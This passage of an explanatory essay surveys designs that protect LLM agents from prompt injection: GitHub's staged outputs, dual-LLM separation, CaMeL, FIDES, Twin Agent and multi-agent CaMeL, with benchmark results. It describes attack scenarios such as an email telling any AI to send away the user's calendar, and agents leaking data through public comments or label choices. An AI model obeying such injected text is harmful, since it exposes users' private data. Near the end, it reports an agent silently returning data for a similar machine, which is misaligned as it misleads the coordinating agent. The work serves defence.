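The agent then starts in a container behind a firewall that allows connections only to listed sites. It has no permission to write to GitHub. A credential proxy holds the key for the AI model, and another trusted container holds the credentials for the agent's tools.

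To comment on the report, the agent calls a tool. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the tool checks the form of the request, adds one line to a file and reports success, although nothing has changed on GitHub yet. In the specification's example, the line is for a new issue about a memory leak and contains the type of change, a title, a description and two labels.

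After the agent finishes, the system masks any known secrets in the agent's files. It then passes the proposals to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets, harmful code and signs of prompt injection. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that this check uses the same AI engine as the original agent unless the maintainers choose another. If the check finds a threat or breaks down, the workflow stops. Maintainers can turn the check off.

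Finally, separate jobs apply the approved proposals. Each job should have only the permissions it needs, so a job that creates issues can't change code. The specification requires these steps, in this order:

1. Check that the proposal has the right fields.
2. Check that the number of proposals of each type is within the limit.
3. Clean up the text.
4. Remove links to unlisted sites, if the maintainers have set a list.
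5. Check that the proposal is for a permitted project. By default, this is only the project where the workflow runs.
6. Replace temporary references with the numbers of real items.
7. Make the change on GitHub.

If a proposal fails a check, the system does not apply it. If there are too many proposals of one type, it rejects all of them instead of choosing which to keep.

The tool that records proposals runs alongside the agent, so a hijacked agent might be able to write to the proposals file directly. The later jobs guard against this by checking everything again. The agent cannot reach those jobs, which receive its proposals only as a stored file.

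A manipulated agent could still do some harm at most stages:

| Stage | What a manipulated agent could still do |
|---|---|
| Checking roles | Nothing, because it has not started. But a trusted member could paste a stranger's text into a report. |
| Cleaning the input | Nothing yet, but instructions in ordinary sentences get through. |
| Running the agent | Read everything its tools show it, send data to allowed sites, run up model costs or do the job badly. |
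| Recording proposals | Propose any permitted type of change, with false or misleading text. |
| Masking secrets | Disguise a secret, since the system looks for exact matches. |
| Looking for threats | Write a proposal that the second agent wrongly accepts. |
| Applying changes | Nothing more, because it has finished. But its accepted proposals take effect. |

Prompt injection could also work on the second agent, especially if it uses the same model as the first. But the second agent has no permission to change the project, so the attacker would gain only a wrong verdict, and the limits on type and number would still apply.

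Staged writes make some work awkward. The agent can't respond to the result of a change, because no change takes effect until the agent has finished. To mention a newly proposed issue in a comment, it has to use a temporary name, since the issue has no number yet. It also can't make types of changes that the maintainers didn't anticipate. GitHub argues that the alternatives are worse: an agent that can only give advice, one that waits for a person to approve everything, or one with far too much access.

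The limits are settings, and changing one number can remove the cap on how many changes the agent may propose. To detect tampering, the system compares the configuration with a stored fingerprint and does not run if they don't match. However, a person who controls the repository can rewrite the whole workflow, so GitHub recommends protecting the main branch and requiring review of changes.

### When a harmful request is perfectly valid

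A harmful proposal can pass all of these checks. For example, the injected paragraph might lead the agent to comment that users can stop the crash by turning off the recipe app's automatic updates. Users who did this would miss later security fixes, but the comment would pass because it is a single comment of normal length, on the right issue, with no links or secrets. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate text within its limits, and recommends monitoring and regular reviews.

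Limiting how many actions each run can take reduces the damage from each successful attack. If 1% of injected reports work, an attacker who files 200 succeeds twice on average. With a limit of one comment per run, those two successes produce two bad comments. If each run could comment on all 500 of the recipe app's open issues, they would produce 1,000.

The limit applies to each run, however, so the attacker can get more comments posted by filing more reports. The maintainers would also need to limit how often the workflow runs. Even one comment may be enough to cause harm if many people read it and follow its advice.

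A size limit works best against bulk theft. An agent that can post only 1,000 characters can't publish a company's entire source code in one comment, but it can still publish a 20-character password.

Restricting the type of change can prevent much more harm. Suppose the agent can't write comments and can only choose one of eight labels for each report. A choice among eight options carries three bits of information (2³ = 8). A random 20-character password, drawn from the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard, contains about 131 bits. The agent would need at least 44 runs to leak the password through its choice of labels, whereas one short comment could contain the whole password. The agent also couldn't give the bad advice about updates, because none of the labels expresses it.

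The worst remaining outcome would be a wrong label, which someone can correct in seconds. But the agent would also be much less useful. Free text is both valuable and dangerous because it can express almost anything, and without it the agent could no longer ask the stranger which phone they use or explain how to avoid the crash.

A pull request is a useful compromise for code. It can contain free text and harmful code, but it doesn't change the app until someone merges it, so the danger depends on how carefully the maintainers review it.

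Limits on output also can't compensate for an agent that can read too much. *GitLost* (Levi) describes how the security company Noma used an issue in a public project to make an agentic workflow reveal data from private projects in the same organisation. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent had permission to read across the whole organisation and that the data got out through ordinary public comments. No real attack using the flaw was confirmed.

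The queue followed its rules, which permitted comments. The failure was in the agent's read access. If the agent could have read only the public project, it would have had no private data to post.

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. This rule would have prevented this arrangement. A stranger can't read an organisation's private projects, so an agent reading a stranger's bug report shouldn't be able to either.

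By this rule, the recipe app's agent is fairly safe. Strangers can usually comment on a public project and propose changes to it, so an attacker who hijacks the agent gains few new powers. The attacker does gain some credibility, because readers may trust a comment from the project's own workflow more than one from an unknown account. By default, GitHub labels the text as AI-generated, which may make readers more cautious, and links to the run that produced it, which helps maintainers trace a bad comment.

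### When another model reads the result

Permission to read items matters more when the reader is a language model. A person who sees an odd instruction in a comment will probably ignore it, but an agent might follow it. An attacker could therefore use an agent with few permissions to send instructions to one with many.

Saved notes can carry an injected instruction between agents as well as between sessions. If an agent that reads strangers' reports shares its notes with one that handles only trusted material, a stranger's instructions may reach the second agent without passing through its input checks.

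GitHub addresses this by sorting runs into four levels of trust and keeping separate notes for each. A run can read notes from higher levels but never from lower ones. This is stricter than inspecting the notes for suspicious text, since it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The drawback is that a trusted agent can't use anything a less trusted one has learned, even if it is harmless.

Public comments are harder to separate in this way. If the recipe app's agent summarises a stranger's report, the summary appears under the workflow's name, even though the stranger influenced it. Another agent that trusts comments from the workflow would then trust the stranger's words. To avoid this, the maintainers would have to trust the summary as little as the report it came from.

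## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Some designs apply OpenSSH's privilege separation to language models, so that they don't have to rely on an agent to distrust untrusted text. One model reads the text and has almost no permissions, while another has the permissions and does not see the text.

### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into three parts:

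- A quarantined model reads untrusted text. It has no tools, and the design assumes that it could start working for an attacker at any moment.
- A privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use. It never sees untrusted text.
- A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes data between the models.

Suppose a conference emails a user an invitation to give a talk. The user asks an agent to read the email, add the talk to the calendar if the time is free, and send a draft of the talk to the address in the email. The email ends with an instruction for any AI that reads it to send the user's whole calendar to someone else.

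In Willison's design, the privileged model requests the invitation from the controller, which fetches the email, stores it under a name such as $VAR1, and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests that the quarantined model find the address in $VAR1, and the controller stores the answer as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to send the draft to $VAR2, and the controller fills in the real address. The injected paragraph reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot open the calendar or send email.

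Letting the quarantined model write a summary for the privileged one would undo the separation. An attacker who controls the quarantined model also controls its summary and can put malicious instructions there, which the privileged model would then read with all its tools available. In one test in *Twin Agent*, the reading model passed on the attacker's chosen message every time. Because of this risk, Willison forbids forwarding the quarantined model's unfiltered output. He makes an exception for answers that ordinary code can check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

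Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model makes the rest of the work useless. The privileged model also trusts the user's request, even if the user has pasted a stranger's text into it.

The conference invitation raises two more problems. The privileged model cannot determine whether the user is free, because it receives only a variable name in place of the proposed time. The quarantined model might also return the attacker's address instead of the conference's, and the controller would then send the draft to the attacker.

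### Letting only numbers and fixed choices across

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns Willison's exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. Free text stays in variables the privileged model cannot read.

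For the invitation, the quarantined model could choose "Friday 15:00" from a list of the week's time slots. The privileged model would receive the slot, compare it with the calendar and decide whether to add the talk. The injected paragraph could not reach the privileged model, because no slot means "send the calendar to someone else". A long list of numbers could in principle encode a sentence, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists.

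They tested the method on three agents, each in an ordinary version and a separated one.

The shopping agent handled 500 requests in a simulated online shop. The attacker put an instruction to leave the page in a review of the right product. In the separated version, the quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and on how relevant it was. The privileged model saw only the number of reviews and the two median scores.

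The calendar agent arranged meetings by email between 100 pairs of simulated people. The attacker replied to the agent's emails by asking for everything in the user's calendar. The separated version worked as in the invitation example, with a list of time slots.

The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real bug reports, to which the attacker had added a request to create an unrelated file. The quarantined model reported the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and numbers identifying suspicious files and lines. A model that had not seen the bug report used this information to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge that had seen the report then picked a plan but could return only its number.

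| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, separated | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary | Attacks that succeeded, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The attacks were fixed texts. Because the protection does not depend on how the attacker words the instruction, this matters less here than in a test of a filter, where it would be a serious weakness. The zeros mainly confirm that the programmers made no obvious mistake.

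How much performance an agent loses through separation depends on how much of the useful information fits into the permitted forms. A time slot contains nearly everything a calendar agent needs. A bug report explains what the program should have done, which a line number cannot express, and the separated agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Choosing the fields for bug reports also took a lot of testing, and developers would have to do similar work for each new kind of task.

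### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the email

Restricting data types does not stop the privileged model from sending the draft to the wrong address. An email address is free text, so it stays in a variable, and the model would send the draft to whatever address the variable contained.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, also checks the data that goes into each action. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program, before any model has read the invitation. It might look like this:

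```
invitation = find_email("conference invitation")
time = ask_reader("What time is the talk?", invitation)
address = ask_reader("Where should drafts go?", invitation)
if calendar_is_free(time):
    add_to_calendar("Conference talk", time)
send_email(address, attachment=draft)
```

Here, `ask_reader` sends a question and some text to the quarantined model. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The invitation can affect whether the time is free, and so whether the talk goes into the calendar. But the invitation cannot add a line to the program, and no existing line sends the calendar to anyone.

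*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL protects the data. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, which is code that checks these records and allows or denies the action. In the example, the draft is a private file and the address came from a stranger's email. A policy that allows private files to be sent only to people who may read them would stop the draft from being sent.

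The same policy would block the email even if the invitation were legitimate, because the records for a legitimate address and an attacker's address look the same. The user would have to add the conference to the draft's permitted readers, or the developer would have to write a looser policy.

The interpreter, the trusted part of this design, has a known gap. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the invitation mentions a fee. A final value of "no" reveals that the invitation doesn't mention a fee, but the interpreter may record that value as trusted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, credit other researchers with finding this gap and call for better tracking.

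Papers disagree about how CaMeL affects task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all attacks with comparable task performance on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. But when *Twin Agent* tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent, while reducing attack success from 41.5% to zero.

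This rerun allowed the privileged model only three attempts at a working program instead of the usual ten. *Twin Agent* reports an original result of about 35%, so the lower limit explains only a small part of the loss. Much of the rest probably comes from planning too early. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures in their own tests of CaMeL happened because the program had to be complete before the agent had seen any data. For example, if the invitation asked speakers to fill in a form first, the program above would have no step for it.

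### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain that it gives every piece of data two labels, one for trust and one for secrecy. If the agent makes a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label combines the old ones:

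label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

The operator ⊔ combines two labels into the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Anything made from trusted and untrusted data is therefore untrusted. If the secrecy label is a list of permitted readers, the combined list contains only people on both original lists. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

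The text that the acting model works from has labels too. If the model read the invitation, all of that text would become untrusted, so FIDES puts the invitation in a variable. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to a tool without reading it.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a restricted form, such as yes or no.
- It can open the variable and read everything, after which its context counts as untrusted.

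FIDES checks the labels before each action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies as sufficient for most situations. The first allows a consequential action only if the agent chose it in a trusted context, and the second allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

An agent that learned only the time slot could add the talk to the calendar if the policy treats time slots as safe. An agent that opened the invitation could still tell the user what was in it, but would need approval to change the calendar. Neither could send the draft to the address in the invitation without approval, because the address is untrusted and its owner is not one of the draft's permitted readers.

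Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policies were on. Some attacks succeeded with the policies off, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent because of its extra machinery.

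### Letting some text through

Two studies from 2026 relaxed Willison's rule and let the reading model send some free text.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested 22,899 attack emails from a public Microsoft competition on a single agent running on GPT-5 mini. Of these, 649 made the agent send an unauthorised email. Cheng and Tsao then tried those 649 on three defended versions. One split the work between a reader, which could save a summary but not send email, and an actor, which could send email but saw only the summary. Another used a structured message with separate fields for the sender, the subject, a summary and any requested actions, and the third combined both defences.

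| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 (100%) |
| Single agent with structured messages | 92 (14.18%) |
| Reader and actor | 2 (0.31%) |
| Reader and actor with structured messages | 0 |

Splitting the tools helped much more than structuring the messages, but the figures probably exaggerate both effects. The single agent's attack success rate is 100% by definition, because Cheng and Tsao kept only the attacks that had worked on it. Models' responses vary between runs, so some of those attacks would probably have failed on a second run even without any defence.

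Cheng and Tsao call the defence structural, meaning that it works however the model behaves. That is true of the reader, which has no tool for sending email. But in the version with both protections, 63.7% of the summaries still contained injected material, and the actor read them. The actor's good record therefore depended partly on the model ignoring that material. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive the summary or measure how many legitimate tasks the agents completed.

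*Twin Agent*, from July 2026, limits the length of the message instead of its form. An Explore Agent reads everything, including what the Safe Agent has done so far, but cannot act. The Safe Agent acts, and receives only a short hint about what to do next. Hints are limited to 100 characters in most tests and 200 on AgentDojo. A separate check blocks hints that look like injected instructions.

This relies on the observation that attacks on recent models tend to need long, persuasive texts. A useful hint can be much shorter, because the Safe Agent already has most of the information it needs. For example, "The crash happens when a recipe has no photo" takes fewer than 50 characters.

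| Test | Model | Version | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing (232 tasks) | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | | No messages allowed | 0% | 0% |
| | | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance (60 tasks) | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
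| | | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |

The version with no messages between the models fixed no bugs, because the acting model received no information about them. Sending it one short hint at a time restored all the lost performance, at about twice the cost of running the undefended agent. Some losses don't show up in the averages. For example, completion on AgentDojo's messaging tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

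The attacks in the table were not designed to defeat Twin Agent. An attack that the researchers designed for that purpose succeeded in 11 of 232 bug-fixing tasks (4.7%). When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded, so they consider the defense's failures random. Random failures are still a risk for a project that accepts reports from anyone. If each report had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who filed 20 would succeed at least once about 62% of the time. *Twin Agent* acknowledges that the design has no formal guarantee.

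### Can a general-purpose agent have guarantees?

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they and their defences depend on current kinds of language models. They recommend limiting what agents can do, so that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the text cannot trigger an action with consequences. For example, a customer service agent might only choose from a few prepared actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never read the results of those actions.

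Debenedetti, Daniel Fabian and Florian Tramèr worked on both CaMeL and *Design Patterns*, so this is not a dispute between rival camps. *Design Patterns* presents CaMeL's approach as one of six patterns, each of which reduces flexibility somewhat.

The later Twin Agent design completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent, but did so by giving up the guarantee against injected instructions. Jacob and colleagues' design provides such a guarantee, but only for tasks with suitable fields. CaMeL can attempt a wide range of tasks with its guarantee, but fails at many of them. None of these designs yet gives a general-purpose agent both a guarantee and its full usefulness, so the doubt expressed in 2025 still seems justified.

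Security guarantees appear to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in a system of several cooperating agents, using five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are presumably better at writing programs that anticipate what the data will look like.

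The benefit is becoming harder to measure. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, so these attacks can no longer be used to test whether a defence helps such a model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because stronger attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

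### Counting the approvals that an agent needs

Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison, between an agent that must obey strict policies and an undefended agent that may do anything, is unfair to secure designs. Real products usually make an undefended agent ask a person before it does anything important. A secure design can skip many of those questions, because its policy has already established that the action is safe from prompt injection.

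They therefore propose measuring autonomy, the share of important actions that an agent can safely take without human approval. In practice they measure the share of tasks that the agent completes without needing any approval, and the total number of approvals in the tasks it completes.

They also built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. FIDES enforces its policies without telling the model about them, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and then find that it needs approval for everything else. Prudentia's model knows the policies and has to justify opening a variable before it does so. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

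| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels and policies | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, security more than doubles what an agent can do alone. The total number of approvals can mislead because it leaves out failed tasks, so an agent that failed every task requiring approval would get a perfect score of zero. With the newer o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% compared with 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

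The comparison also assumes that people refuse every harmful request. Tired users often approve dangerous commands, and each question gives them another chance to do so, so this assumption probably makes the basic agent look safer than it would be.

Prudentia also lets the user vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring an important action. The user can read the email once and declare it trustworthy, and the agent can then do all ten without asking. This saves nine interruptions, but if the user overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, the agent will trust that too.

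In a second test, the agents had to post a comment or vote for a post on simulated websites. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the website, but never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. These tasks suit the design unusually well, because the agent can post a comment without reading what strangers have written.

### False facts in a valid form

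All these designs control what untrusted text can make an agent do, but they cannot verify that the text is true. If the invitation gives the wrong day for the talk, the agent will still put "Friday 15:00" in the calendar because it is a valid time slot.

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, distinguish prompt injection from data injection, in which harmful material corrupts a task the user did request. For example, a user may ask an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. If the agent finds a fake guide, it may install harmful software while doing exactly what the user said. No design can fully separate the guide from the agent's actions in this case, because the user asked the agent to follow the guide.

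A fixed sequence of actions does not prevent this sort of harm either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text in a calendar entry can change the content of that email, though it cannot change the recipient or add another email.

Some false facts do no more harm with an agent than without one. For example, the sender of an invitation could also give the wrong day to a person reading it. A model that reads only that invitation therefore meets Bernstein's standard. It fails the standard if it reads several people's emails together, because one sender could then change what the model reports about another. *Design Patterns* suggests giving each document to a separate model, so that a malicious invoice, for instance, can only affect what is reported about that invoice.

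Combining many sources can also help. In the shopping test, the privileged model used the median review score, which one false review can hardly change. If nine honest reviews score a product 8 and one false review scores it 0, the median is still 8. But an attacker with ten false reviews could bring the median down to 0, and all ten scores would be in the correct form.

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the bug-fixing agent's quarantined model point to irrelevant code. The acting model would then receive a valid file number and line number for code that works correctly, and might waste time on it or break something. The tests did not measure this because they counted an attack as successful only if the agent created the requested file.

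### Trusting another agent's report

A system of several agents can fail even if each one is secure by itself. In large tasks, a coordinating agent often gives instructions to specialists, such as one that searches a database and another that sends messages. Each specialist treats the coordinator as its user and trusts what the coordinator tells it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system from three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The database agent found untrusted text and returned it to the coordinator, whose program correctly handled it as data. But the program then included a summary of that text in its instruction to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, including the part a stranger had influenced. The system sent private information to an outsider even though each agent had followed its own rules.

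Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the same weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents that can take in untrusted data, even if each agent is secure on its own. They assume only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of steps, such as finding something out and then giving another agent an instruction based on it.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into two parts: an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model may read, and data, which that model can refer to only by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. The coordinator therefore has to write something like "send the provided text to the provided recipient" and attach the text and the recipient as data. Records of where the data came from travel with it.

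The comparison used three versions of the multi-agent AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. Protecting each agent separately reduced the average to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded involved misplaced trust between agents. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded. On the industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than separately protected agents, or 0.85 points fewer with the two strongest models.

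The drop from 0.2% to zero is small, but these attacks were not written to exploit trust between agents. An attacker who knew about that weakness could presumably succeed more often against separately protected agents. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies only to strict hierarchies, in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. Extending it to agents that communicate freely or share a memory remains an open problem.

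An agent's report can also mislead without an attacker. In some of the maintenance tasks, a specialist could not find data for the machine or dates the coordinator had asked about, so it returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The coordinator's program did not check for this and used the wrong figures. Tracking where the data came from would not have caught the mistake, because the figures were genuine and came from the right database.
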